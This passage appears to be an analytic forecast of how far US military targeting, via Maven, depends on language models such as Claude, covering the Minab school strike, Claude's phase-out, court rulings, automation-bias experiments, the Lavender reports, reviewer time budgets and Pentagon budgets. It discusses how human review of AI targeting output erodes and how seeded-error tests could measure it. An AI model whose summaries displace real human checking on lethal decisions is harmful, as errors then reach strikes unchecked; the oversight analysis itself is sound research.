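The first day's total of 1,000 targets reveals little about how fast anyone could decide. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite the Post when they write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly that many targets in the first 24 hours. But the Post's opening sentence, as The News prints it, is about *striking* 1,000 targets in that time. The difference matters for the forecast because most of those targets had probably been selected in the preceding weeks or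 months. Intelligence staff build their target database long before a war, and the United States chose when to start this one. Claude may well have helped select the targets, but a staff with months to prepare could have drawn up the list by older methods.

### The school in Minab

Also on the first day, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Klare writes that most of the dead were children. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found the building had been part of the adjacent Iranian base until it was "fenced off" sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), whose databases feed Maven, apparently missed the change.

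Accounts differ on why nobody caught the mistake. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and spoke of "human error in wartime". Fecteau, in Global Security Review, also blames flawed intelligence and says that people had validated the strike with satellite imagery. Defense One argues that Central Command was acquiring targets faster than it could verify them against data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery. According to Klare, a preliminary Central Command assessment found that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

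These explanations conflict on whether an independent check took place. In Fecteau's version, reviewers looked at imagery of a school and approved the strike anyway, while in Defense One's, the comparison with imagery data either did not happen or came too late. The dates also weaken the explanation from speed. The record had been wrong for at least nine years when the missile hit, and if staff had listed the building before the war, they had time to recheck it. Speed could still have contributed if Maven let planners move so many old records towards a strike that nobody could recheck them all.

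Nobody has established that a language model had any part in the strike, and CBS News could not verify whether anyone used Claude for it. Defense One quotes a Pentagon logistics programmer who told a local news site that the department was integrating "a Claude-based system" with many core operational decisions, but the programmer was describing the department in general. The phrase "AI-generated target list" could refer to a computer-vision model, a ranking algorithm or a language model.

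If Claude did summarise the file on the building, it would probably have repeated the error, because the error was in the DIA's record. A planner reading the record directly would have seen the same error, so removing Claude would have left the school on the list. The strike would be evidence of dependence on a model's judgement only if the reviewers had read Claude's summary and opened nothing else, and even then it would be a single case. Minab is stronger evidence of dependence on an uncorrected database, a problem much older than language models.

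### Taking Claude out

Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, Trump told the government on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. That same day, Hegseth announced on social media that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. The Pentagon made the label official on 5 March, according to Fatimah's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

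By then the military was already using Claude in the war. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Fortune (2026) that its leaders had had a "whoa moment" when they realised they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". Michael's words and the continued use of Claude suggest that switching it off overnight would have hurt the military, but not how much. Trump's order allowed six months for the removal, so commanders broke no rule by continuing to use Claude. Kahn told Scientific American that changing software inside the Pentagon can be "excruciating", and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. A product that nobody depended on for strikes might have taken just as long to remove.

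The phase-out resembles a natural experiment but probably can't serve as a removal test. That would require a period of heavy bombing in which Central Command had no language model, and counts of strike decisions before and after the change. The Pentagon has published no such counts, and the dates suggest that Central Command never had such a period. The 38 days in the White House's count ended on 6 April. Stanley had said on 17 March that even *starting* the move would take more than a month. On 8 June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements. Michael told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", which probably means between late April and July. So Claude was in place during the busiest weeks of the war, and Maven's users apparently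 had other language models available when they gave it up.

The switch shows that dependence on this vendor was limited. An official had said in February that rivals were behind, but about seven months later, by Michael's account in Vincent, they had taken over about 90 percent of the classified work. Michael had strong reason to present the change as a success, but no one has reported that operations stopped because Claude was unavailable. The quality of the work may have fallen without anyone measuring it. Every model fails in its own ways, according to Scientific American, so an analyst who had learned over months where Claude tended to go wrong had to start again with ChatGPT or Grok.

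These events don't show what would happen if the Pentagon had to give up language models altogether. It could have turned the language tools off and gone back to the earlier Maven, which would have ended its reliance on Anthropic in days. Instead, it kept a supplier that it had labelled a security risk until others were ready. That is some evidence that officials valued having a language model in the system, although they may have valued it for office work as much as for targeting.

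The Marine Corps may have come closer to a real test of removing Claude. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs the Corps' Project Dynamis, told the defence publisher Janes on 20 March that the Marines would not be using Claude in Maven. Until shortly before then, Claude had been the only model authorised for classified settings, and the Pentagon did not announce its agreements with eight other companies until 1 May. OpenAI had made a deal in late February, but it is unclear when its models reached Maven. Some Marines may therefore have used Maven without a frontier language model for about six weeks. If so, their records from that period would be more useful to a forecaster than all the anonymous testimony about Iran. They would still be a weak guide to Central Command, because the Corps had not yet opened Maven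 to all its commands and many Marines would have had little time to grow dependent on Claude.

### The court cases

Hegseth's formal determination rested on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026), from a technology industry association that opposes the designation, describes both cases. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims and found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. Her order also blocked Trump's government-wide ban. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the order still left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

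On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. That law defines a supply chain risk with words such as "sabotage" and "manipulate", which Anthropic argued imply bad intent. The majority disagreed and considered only the company's actions, not its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor able to enforce limits that the department finds unreasonable becomes a supply chain risk.

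On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit* that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the request. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The outcome matters little to this forecast, because a win would remove the security risk label without obliging the Pentagon to take Claude back, and other companies' models are in Maven either way.

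The appeals court's reasoning bears more directly on dependence. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and making important military operations fail. Taken literally, that is a claim that some operations depend on a model, at least until staff could work around its loss. But the Pentagon needed the court to take the danger seriously, just as Michael needed reporters to believe that the transition had "been great". Neither statement deserves much weight without an example of an operation that failed or nearly failed, and nobody has made one public.

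### Where this leaves the US military on the scale

Most reported uses of Claude in the Iran war belong at level 1 or level 2, provided that analysts still read the original reports and could have ranked the targets themselves in time. The evidence therefore best supports placing Central Command at level 2 in spring 2026, but that placement is uncertain.

There is perhaps a one-in-three chance that the command had already reached level 3 for pace. The reported fivefold gain and Michael's worry about dependence suggest that it had, but the older Maven could apparently have supported the rate of about 340 strikes a day. Evidence that the command cut its number of analysts per target after Claude arrived would raise this estimate sharply. Dependence for judgement looks less likely, at around one in five, but the war provides almost no evidence either way. Fecteau and the CBS source describe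 human checks but don't say how often a reviewer opened the underlying reports.

The chance that Central Command, which has fought with these tools, is at level 3 for pace in late 2026 should be somewhat higher, perhaps 40 percent. Maven's users have newer models that they reportedly prefer, and they have had more time to build routines around them. They also have several suppliers, so they are less likely to ever have to practise working without a model. Commands that began using Maven more recently, including much of the Marine Corps, are probably at level 1 or 2.

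There is no public evidence that a language model has started a strike at level 4 or level 5, though one report leaves a little doubt. CBS News reported that an internal Pentagon memo suggested the military was using Anthropic's AI in areas including nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare. Some missile defence systems already fire automatically once operators allow it, so a language model used there could in principle be close to a level 4 decision, but it could just as easily be doing routine work such as summarising maintenance reports.

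## Measuring how much the human reviewer still decides

Central Command could move from level 2 to level 3 without an order if officers stopped opening the reports behind the summary. They might stop partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. But a review can also become less thorough while every reviewer stays alert and follows the rules.

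### How advice turns into the decision

The simplest reason a reviewer decides less is the volume of solutions to review. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes a 2025 planning trial in which software from each of two vendors produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours for a single problem and 100 hours for all of them. In practice the officer will read only the few that the software ranks highest, so the ranking will already have ruled out most of the solutions.

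Smaller staffs have the same effect. Twelve analysts who check 120 nominations in an eight-hour shift have 48 minutes for each. If the command moves six of them elsewhere because software now gathers the data, the remaining six have 24 minutes for each. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list this pressure among the risks of such software. They think that leaders may underestimate how many people a complex judgement needs, and that a command that has cut those staff will cope worse when the software fails.

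Analysts lose their skills more gradually. An analyst who hasn't built a target file from raw imagery in two years will take longer to do it and be less sure of the result, which gives them more reason to accept the model's version.

Language models add a difficulty of their own because fluent text can hide omissions. Suppose 39 of the 40 reports on the warehouse describe missiles arriving, and the last one says trucks took them away on Wednesday. A summary that omits the last report can still be accurate in every sentence, so a reviewer who checks each sentence against its source will find nothing wrong. Only someone who reads all 40 reports will notice the gap. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that staff will skip this work because they assume the system "already cross-checks everything".

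### What the staffing and speed figures can support

The claim that 20 people matched a cell of 2,000 comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). The larger cell, from 2003, had a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which staff found possible targets, filtered out the unlawful ones, ranked the rest and assigned them to firing units. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live rounds at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed participants and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise.

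Probasco withheld details of a system still in use, so the published account omits the measure of performance and error rates. Sensors, networks and ordinary software all improved between 2003 and the exercises, and no 20-person cell ran the same exercise without Maven for comparison. Practice targets also raise few of the questions about civilians that a warehouse opposite a clinic would. The result is good evidence that a small staff can now run the process, but it gives little indication of how carefully they checked each target.

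The figure has also changed in the retelling. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Maven cut the *time* needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, whereas Probasco reports a hundredfold difference in the *number of people*. Separately, the U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* credits the corps's new tools with shortening a target's life cycle "from days to minutes". But much of those days may have been spent waiting, so the cycle could have shortened without anyone spending less time on review.

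According to Probasco, Army leaders hope that firing units will use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions in one hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people divided these decisions evenly, each person would have an average of 72 seconds per decision.

The unnamed official claimed a tenfold speed gain from computer vision and a further fivefold gain from language models, but no published method supports these figures. Drew Cukor estimated that 97 of every 100 minutes spent on a target went to data gathering and 3 to analysis. If software made the gathering instantaneous and left the analysis unchanged, the work would be about 33 times faster. The two claimed gains multiply to fifty, which would leave only 2 minutes, so a third of the analysis would have to go too.

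Cukor's percentages are rough, and the official may have meant elapsed time, or gains in different steps that don't multiply. The calculation mainly shows that a command can speed up only so much by cutting clerical work, and that any further gain has to come from spending less time thinking. CSIS describes the 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours against Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which is well short of fiftyfold.

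### How much time each target could have had

Suppose 20 reviewers, the size of the Army's exercise cell, were on duty throughout those 24 hours:

> 20 reviewers × 24 hours × 60 minutes = 28,800 person-minutes
>
> 28,800 person-minutes ÷ 1,000 targets = 28.8 person-minutes per target

Keeping 20 people on duty around the clock takes about 60 people in eight-hour shifts. If two people must check every target, each has 14.4 minutes. Rejected candidates also take time, so if reviewers reject four for every one they approve, the average falls to just under six minutes per candidate.

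The 28.8 minutes is a calculated average and doesn't show how long anyone actually spent reviewing a target. Central Command hasn't said how many reviewers it had, and most of the review probably took place before the war, over years for some targets. If the same 20 posts had also worked on those 1,000 targets for the preceding 90 days, each target would have had about 43 more person-hours of review. The estimate therefore ranges from about half an hour to more than a working week per target, depending on when the reviewing started.

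A file prepared early can go out of date, as the one on the school in Minab did. A short recheck on the day of the strike may be enough for an air base that has stood in the same place for 40 years, but not for a building whose use could have changed.

The calculation becomes more useful later in a campaign, when staff have found more of the targets since the fighting began and have not had years to prepare them. At the campaign's average of about 340 strikes a day, the same 20 posts would have about 85 person-minutes per strike, so the average rate alone does not show that reviewers were short of time. A forecaster would learn more from the number of targets first nominated during the war and the hours between nomination and approval.

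### Experiments on following a machine's advice

The largest relevant experiment is in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and gave them seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

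People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake. But the pattern suggests that people rely on AI most when they know a little about it, which probably describes many soldiers shortly after their command adopts Maven. The experiment is also relevant to lost skill, because participants who got every practice picture wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score.

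In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. On the easier pictures, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians. These estimates are adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores. Because the sample of cadets was small, their true rate could plausibly be between 4 and 12 percent.

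The paper also reports the opposite fault, *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject advice they should have taken. It counts this in 229 of 516 trials for the cadets, or 44.4 percent. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust. Cadets received AI advice in about 516 easy trials in total, and the advice should have been right in roughly half of them. If so, the cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe unless the count includes cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

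The cadets cared little whether the advice came from an AI or a person. They cared more about how well the adviser had been tested, and changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told that testing had been extensive, against 4.6 percent when told it was still under way. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible, but it means that reviewers may check a system less as its reputation grows. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more automation bias errors when a machine is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies.

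Reviewers can therefore catch a smaller share of errors as a model improves, even while the final results get slightly better. Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 files and reviewers catch 80 percent of them, or 40, so 10 get through. A later model makes only 10 errors, but reviewers have grown used to its being right and catch just 20 percent, or 2, so 8 get through.

Israeli soldiers in a more realistic test were less trusting. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a detailed replica of an AI targeting system. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 military personnel in two experiments showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. A reader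 commenting on Schneier's post suspected that the participants had behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. That seems a fair worry, and soldiers in an experiment also don't have a queue of targets waiting.

None of these results measures how persuasive a language model is. In the aircraft studies, the "AI" was a label on a one-word answer, with no supporting argument. The studies also couldn't detect errors of omission, such as a reviewer failing to notice that the summary left out Wednesday's trucks.

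Two studies used language models' own answers. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), 1,364 people answered questions before and after seeing a model's answers. Their accuracy rose from 63 to 69 percent, but their confidence rose more, from 67 to 78 percent. When the model also stated how confident it was, accuracy rose from 62 to 70 percent and confidence from 69 to 85 percent, so the gap between confidence and accuracy more than doubled.

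*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) reports a larger gain in accuracy, from 45.7 to 57.5 percent, after people read a model's analysis. Participants became surer of an answer in 35.9 percent of cases and less sure in 5.1 percent. Some wrote that they had deferred to the analysis as an expert source. Others seem to have changed their minds because the text emphasized one cue or described one possible loss vividly. Neither study involved targeting staff, for whom the effects may be larger or smaller. The results still suggest that a model's text can make people both more accurate and too sure of themselves, and a command that measured only accuracy would record that as a success.

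### The Air Force's planning trials

Military staffs are also trying out AI on courses of action, the alternative plans that a commander chooses between. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment at the Army's staff college in which language models helped officers test such plans in a wargame, and presents the experiment as an example for the wider force. The Air Force has published more numbers, from a series of trials called DASH.

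In the second trial, DASH-2, people and software planned strikes on a given set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude said that not all of the AI plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as a sensor that didn't suit the weather. The U.S. Air Force account nonetheless says the software was about as accurate as people, and mentions one case in which a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. At 70 percent, an officer reviewing ten plans would have to find three bad ones with no obvious signs to identify them.

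The results of DASH-3, in September 2025, looked much better for the machines. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the official figures: 97 percent of the best AI tool's plans were usable, while people took about 19 minutes and only 48 percent of their plans were usable. The 97 percent comes from the best of seven development teams, so the figures compare the top tool with typical human performance.

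Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, under time pressure. Everyone worked from about 20 pages of unclassified background material, and the winning company had cleaned up all of it for its software to read. Producing the options was one of 13 steps towards a plan that units could carry out, and none of the tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force didn't name the companies, so the 97 percent can't be credited to ChatGPT or any other commercial model.

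Even with these discounts, the trials suggest that more human intervention is not always safer. If a tool's plans are better than the staff's, an officer who overrides them will often make things worse. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite failure in 2003, when faulty identification by Patriot missile systems and a habit of relying on the automatic settings contributed to two accidents that killed three people. A command that trusts a 97 percent tool and no longer checks its plans has reached level 3, whether or not that trust is wise.

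### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known account of a review lasting only seconds comes from Israel. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

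The Israeli army denied the account. It said it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and that analysts have to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, also think the claim that decisions took seconds was "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

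According to published descriptions, Lavender scored people by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. It was not a language model, so the case is evidence about human review under pressure, not about ChatGPT or Claude. If the officers' account is right, the check was also poorly chosen, because confirming that a target is a man gives almost no information about whether he is a militant.

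Kahn and colleagues' preferred explanation doesn't settle how much human judgement remained. If a commander rules that anyone who scores above 80 may be approved as a target after a brief look, reviewers who follow that rule show no automation bias, because they are doing what they were told. But the commander has decided only the threshold, and the software makes most of the remaining decisions. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about procedures that have staff trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

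In a passage quoted by a reader of Schneier's post, *Black Box Warfare* repeats the reports of 20-second approvals, although its own participants were wary of the AI. Soldiers may well distrust an algorithm when asked for their personal judgement and still approve its targets quickly when their unit's procedure and workload require it. That makes orders, quotas and staffing levels better evidence for the forecast than experiments on individual psychology.

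### Whether the saved time goes into judgement

Defenders of these systems reply that AI gives people more time for judgement. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect planners to turn from tedious calculation to oversight. *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in *International Security*, argues on economic grounds that as machine learning makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable because prediction needs both.

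By Cukor's percentages, a team that works 80 hours on a set of targets would spend 77.6 of them gathering data and 2.4 analyzing it. If software halved the gathering time, it would free 38.8 hours, and the team could spend about 17 times as long on analysis. But the command could also use those hours to process nearly twice as many targets, or release almost half the staff, and then each target would get no more analysis than before. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco promise both better oversight and lower manpower, but a command would have to divide the freed hours between them.

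How armies use the gain will depend on what commanders ask for. An army that wants 1,000 decisions an hour intends to use much of it for speed. There are also signs of the better outcome. Probasco describes soldiers in Scarlet Dragon who noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to fix it, which inattentive soldiers could not have done. Even if *Prediction and Judgment* is right about the value of judgement, commands may not supply more of it, since armies often run short of things they value.

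### What a forecaster would want measured

The tests for level 3 consist of four measurements. The nearest public evidence for each comes from an experiment or a disputed press account.

| Measure | What to ask a command for | Nearest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | The share of the model's outputs that reviewers reject, separately for those that later proved right and wrong | Kahn and colleagues' cadets, on aircraft pictures |
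| Review time | Minutes per target, with a log of the original sources that the reviewer opened | The disputed 20 seconds for Lavender |
| Seeded errors | The share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch on ordinary shifts | The same cadets, who followed about 8 percent of wrong recommendations |
| Drills without the model | The number, speed and quality of decisions with the language tools off | DASH-3's figures for human planners |

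No military appears to have published any of these for a language model in a working targeting headquarters. The Air Force may have come closest to the fourth. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a more recent DASH trial in which software compared the crews' baseline runs with runs that used the vendors' tools, which is a small removal test. The article reports that good tools free up an operator's mental resources but gives no figures, so the underlying data would be worth a congressional staffer's request.

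Seeded errors are probably the most informative of the four, but a reliable estimate requires many of them. If reviewers catch all 50 seeded errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To rule out a miss rate above 1 percent, they would have to catch about 300 without missing any. Seeded errors should also be about as rare as real ones, because people search harder when they expect to find something. At one seeded error per 100 files, 50 errors require 5,000 files, or about two weeks' work for a command that reviews 340 a day.

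The experiments give little reason to change the earlier estimate of a 20 percent chance that Central Command had come to depend on a model for judgement. Trained people resist most bad advice in short tests, but no published experiment has tested them late in a shift with 300 summaries still to read. One good seeded-error test at the command would outweigh all of this evidence. If reviewers missed more than half of the planted errors and usually opened only the summary, the estimate should rise to perhaps 80 percent. If they caught nine in ten of the errors on ordinary shifts, it should fall to 5 percent or less.

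## Reading budgets and contracts

No military has published a seeded-error test, but the Pentagon publishes a budget request every year with thousands of line items. Budget requests are weaker evidence than a test would be, because they show what officials wanted to buy and only indirectly what officers rely on. But they come out on a schedule, and officials have to justify them to Congress, which can refuse to fund them.

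### From prototype to running costs

A command that wants a tool to summarise the forty reports on the warehouse will often start with a prototype agreement, under which a company builds a trial version. If the trial goes well, the Pentagon signs a production contract and buys licences for many users. The tool may then become a program of record, an approved program with its own continuing place in the budget. From then on, much of the money goes on licence renewals, servers, training and repairs to keep it running.

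A prototype agreement is almost no evidence of dependence, because its purpose is to find out whether anyone needs the tool. If the command cancels it, analysts go back to reading the reports themselves. A production contract shows that users wanted to keep the tool. Program status makes the tool harder to cancel, so commanders can plan on having it in five years and may start to give up the analysts it replaces. Running costs are usually better evidence than any of these, since few organisations pay for overnight repairs unless the work can't wait until morning.

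The US Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, for example, plans a contract for the daily operation of its supply software from August 2027 to May 2032. The software has to be available at every hour of the year to 18,000 users at 252 sites. The Air Force clearly depends on it, but uses it to track stock. Round-the-clock support is therefore good evidence that someone depends on a tool, but a forecaster still has to establish what the tool has to do with strikes.

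### Maven's money since 2024

Maven left the prototype stage in May 2024, when the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year production contract worth up to $480 million. The first order, for more software licences, was worth $153 million, according to Defense Daily. That September, a separate five-year Army contract of about $100 million extended access to all the armed services (GovConWire, *Palantir Receives $100M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Expansion*, 2024). In May 2025 the Pentagon added $795 million to the production contract, bringing it to nearly $1.3 billion through May 2029, according to Defense Daily.

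Most of these figures are ceilings on what the Pentagon may order, and it doesn't have to reach them. Its first order used only about a third of the original $480 million. A higher ceiling shows that officials expected demand to grow.

On 9 March 2026, in the second week of the Iran war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record. Feinberg wrote in his memo that this would "provide the stable funding and resourcing necessary" to develop it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). CSIS quotes another passage, in which he wanted "AI-enabled decisionmaking" to be the cornerstone of CJADC2 (JADC2 in older documents), the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and weapons across the services. The order is good evidence that Maven will still exist in 2030, but it doesn't distinguish Maven's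 language tools from its maps.

The request for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, followed in April. In its *Overview* (2026), the Department of War asks for $2.3 billion for Maven together with the Joint Fires Network, a related battle-management program. That sum is for 2027 alone, although ISS Tracker's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* spreads it over five years.

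The justification accompanying the budget request is more informative than the total. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026), Maven's funding is part of the Mission Command Applications program, for which the Pentagon wants more than $2 billion in 2027 and more than $1.9 billion in each of the following four years, a total of at least $9.6 billion. More than $1.5 billion of the 2027 money would expand access to Maven. HigherGov's contracting database entry *JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities* links these applications to the budget line of the same name, and the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists the amounts for that line.

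| Budget item | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | Growth, 2026 to 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission Command Applications, including Maven | Over $103 million | Over $240 million | Over $2 billion | About 8 times |
| The whole JADC2 line | $413 million | $569 million | $2,110 million | 3.7 times |
| Joint Fires Network, research accounts only | None listed | $20 million | $35 million | 1.7 times |
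| All classified research programs | $35.3 billion | $37.2 billion | $58.7 billion | 1.6 times |

The same decision looks like eightfold growth if a reader takes the program, and fourfold growth if they take the budget line that contains it. The JADC2 line can also mislead because its categories changed. In 2025 the Pentagon split it between "system development" ($142 million) and "management support" ($272 million), and in 2026 it put everything under management support. Someone who followed only the management support entry would think the money had doubled between 2025 and 2026, when it had grown by 38 percent.

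The JADC2 line is also misleadingly labelled. It is formally research money, which would normally be weak evidence of dependence, but much of what Mission Command Applications pays for is running cost. The Pentagon's description, quoted in DefenseScoop, lists licences on several networks, connections to new data sources, outside developers and the cloud computing that the applications run on. Planned spending is also nearly flat from 2027 to 2031, which suggests a service that the Pentagon means to keep, since spending on a development project usually falls once the work is finished.

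In 2026 a one-off spending law provided $275 million for the JADC2 budget line, nearly half of its total. The whole 2027 request is in the ordinary annual budget, so the department now treats the program as a regular expense.

The $1.5 billion requested for Maven in 2027 alone is more than the production contract allows through 2029. If Congress agrees to the request, the Pentagon will have to raise the ceiling again or sign a new contract, unless much of the money goes to other companies. Either change would be a further sign and should come soon. Any new terms would be worth reading closely, especially those on repair times or the language tools.

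### What Congress did with the request

Congress handles defense money in two bills. The authorization act sets policy and the amounts the Pentagon may spend, and the appropriations act provides the money. By 3 September 2026, Congress had passed neither for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

The committees had mostly been generous. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 34 votes to 27 on 24 June (*Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026). Defense One (2026) reports that House appropriators cut $9.2 billion from procurement but added $2.2 billion to research, the category that contains Maven's line. The Senate Armed Services Committee authorized the president's ordinary defense request, while Senate appropriators had not released a bill by August. These totals don't show what a committee did to Maven itself, because a committee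 can cut one program by half while its overall total rises. A forecaster has to look up Maven's line number, 0604122D8Z, in the funding tables attached to each bill.

The conditions Congress places on funding can be more informative than the amount. In the 2026 authorization act, Congress withheld half the funds for the Army's Next Generation Command and Control, a system comparable to Maven, until the Army gave more information on testing and fielding (Defense Daily). A similar condition on Maven might slow it slightly but could also produce the first official account of how well reviewers catch its errors. That would be valuable because Congress's auditors found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had not set concrete goals for CJADC2 or tracked progress towards them (CSIS).

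Money also moves between budget lines during the year. The Senate Appropriations Committee set $15 million as the threshold above which these shifts come under special rules, and it requires regular reports on them. A sudden transfer of $100 million into Maven during a war would suggest that a command urgently needed it. A $10 million project to put a new language tool into every target file could fall below the threshold.

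### The four contracts with AI companies

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million. CDAO (2025) said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows" but gave few details.

The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and obtained more than 400 pages of contracts and later amendments, many of them heavily redacted (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). The AI companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses range from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting".

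That wording could cover either a parts catalogue or a target list, so it doesn't show where a use falls on the five-level scale. A page without the word "targeting" also proves little, because the word may have been redacted.

All four contracts also provide for a two-way exchange of information between the company and the Pentagon. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told Biddle that the terms have engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. If the exchange works as intended, a company learns where its model fails in military use and can fix it. A replacement supplier would have to learn all of that again, so the provision probably makes the Pentagon more dependent on its current vendor. The exchange could lead officers to check the model's summaries more carefully by exposing errors, or less carefully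 by building trust that the model hasn't earned.

Maven runs on classified networks, so the most useful document in the release may be a contract that reflects OpenAI's move onto them. The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent documents when it published in September 2026.

The size of these contracts is a poor guide to their importance. If each of the four companies had earned the full $200 million, the total would have been $800 million, about half of what the Pentagon wants for Maven in 2027 alone. But users talk to the models, and the Pentagon could spend the rest of the money on data connections and licences without making anyone more or less dependent on a language model.

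### What vendors allow and who can switch a model off

A contract can also limit what the military does with a model. Anthropic's 2025 contract already included the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons at issue in its dispute with the Pentagon. The May 2026 agreements with eight other companies allow "lawful operational use".

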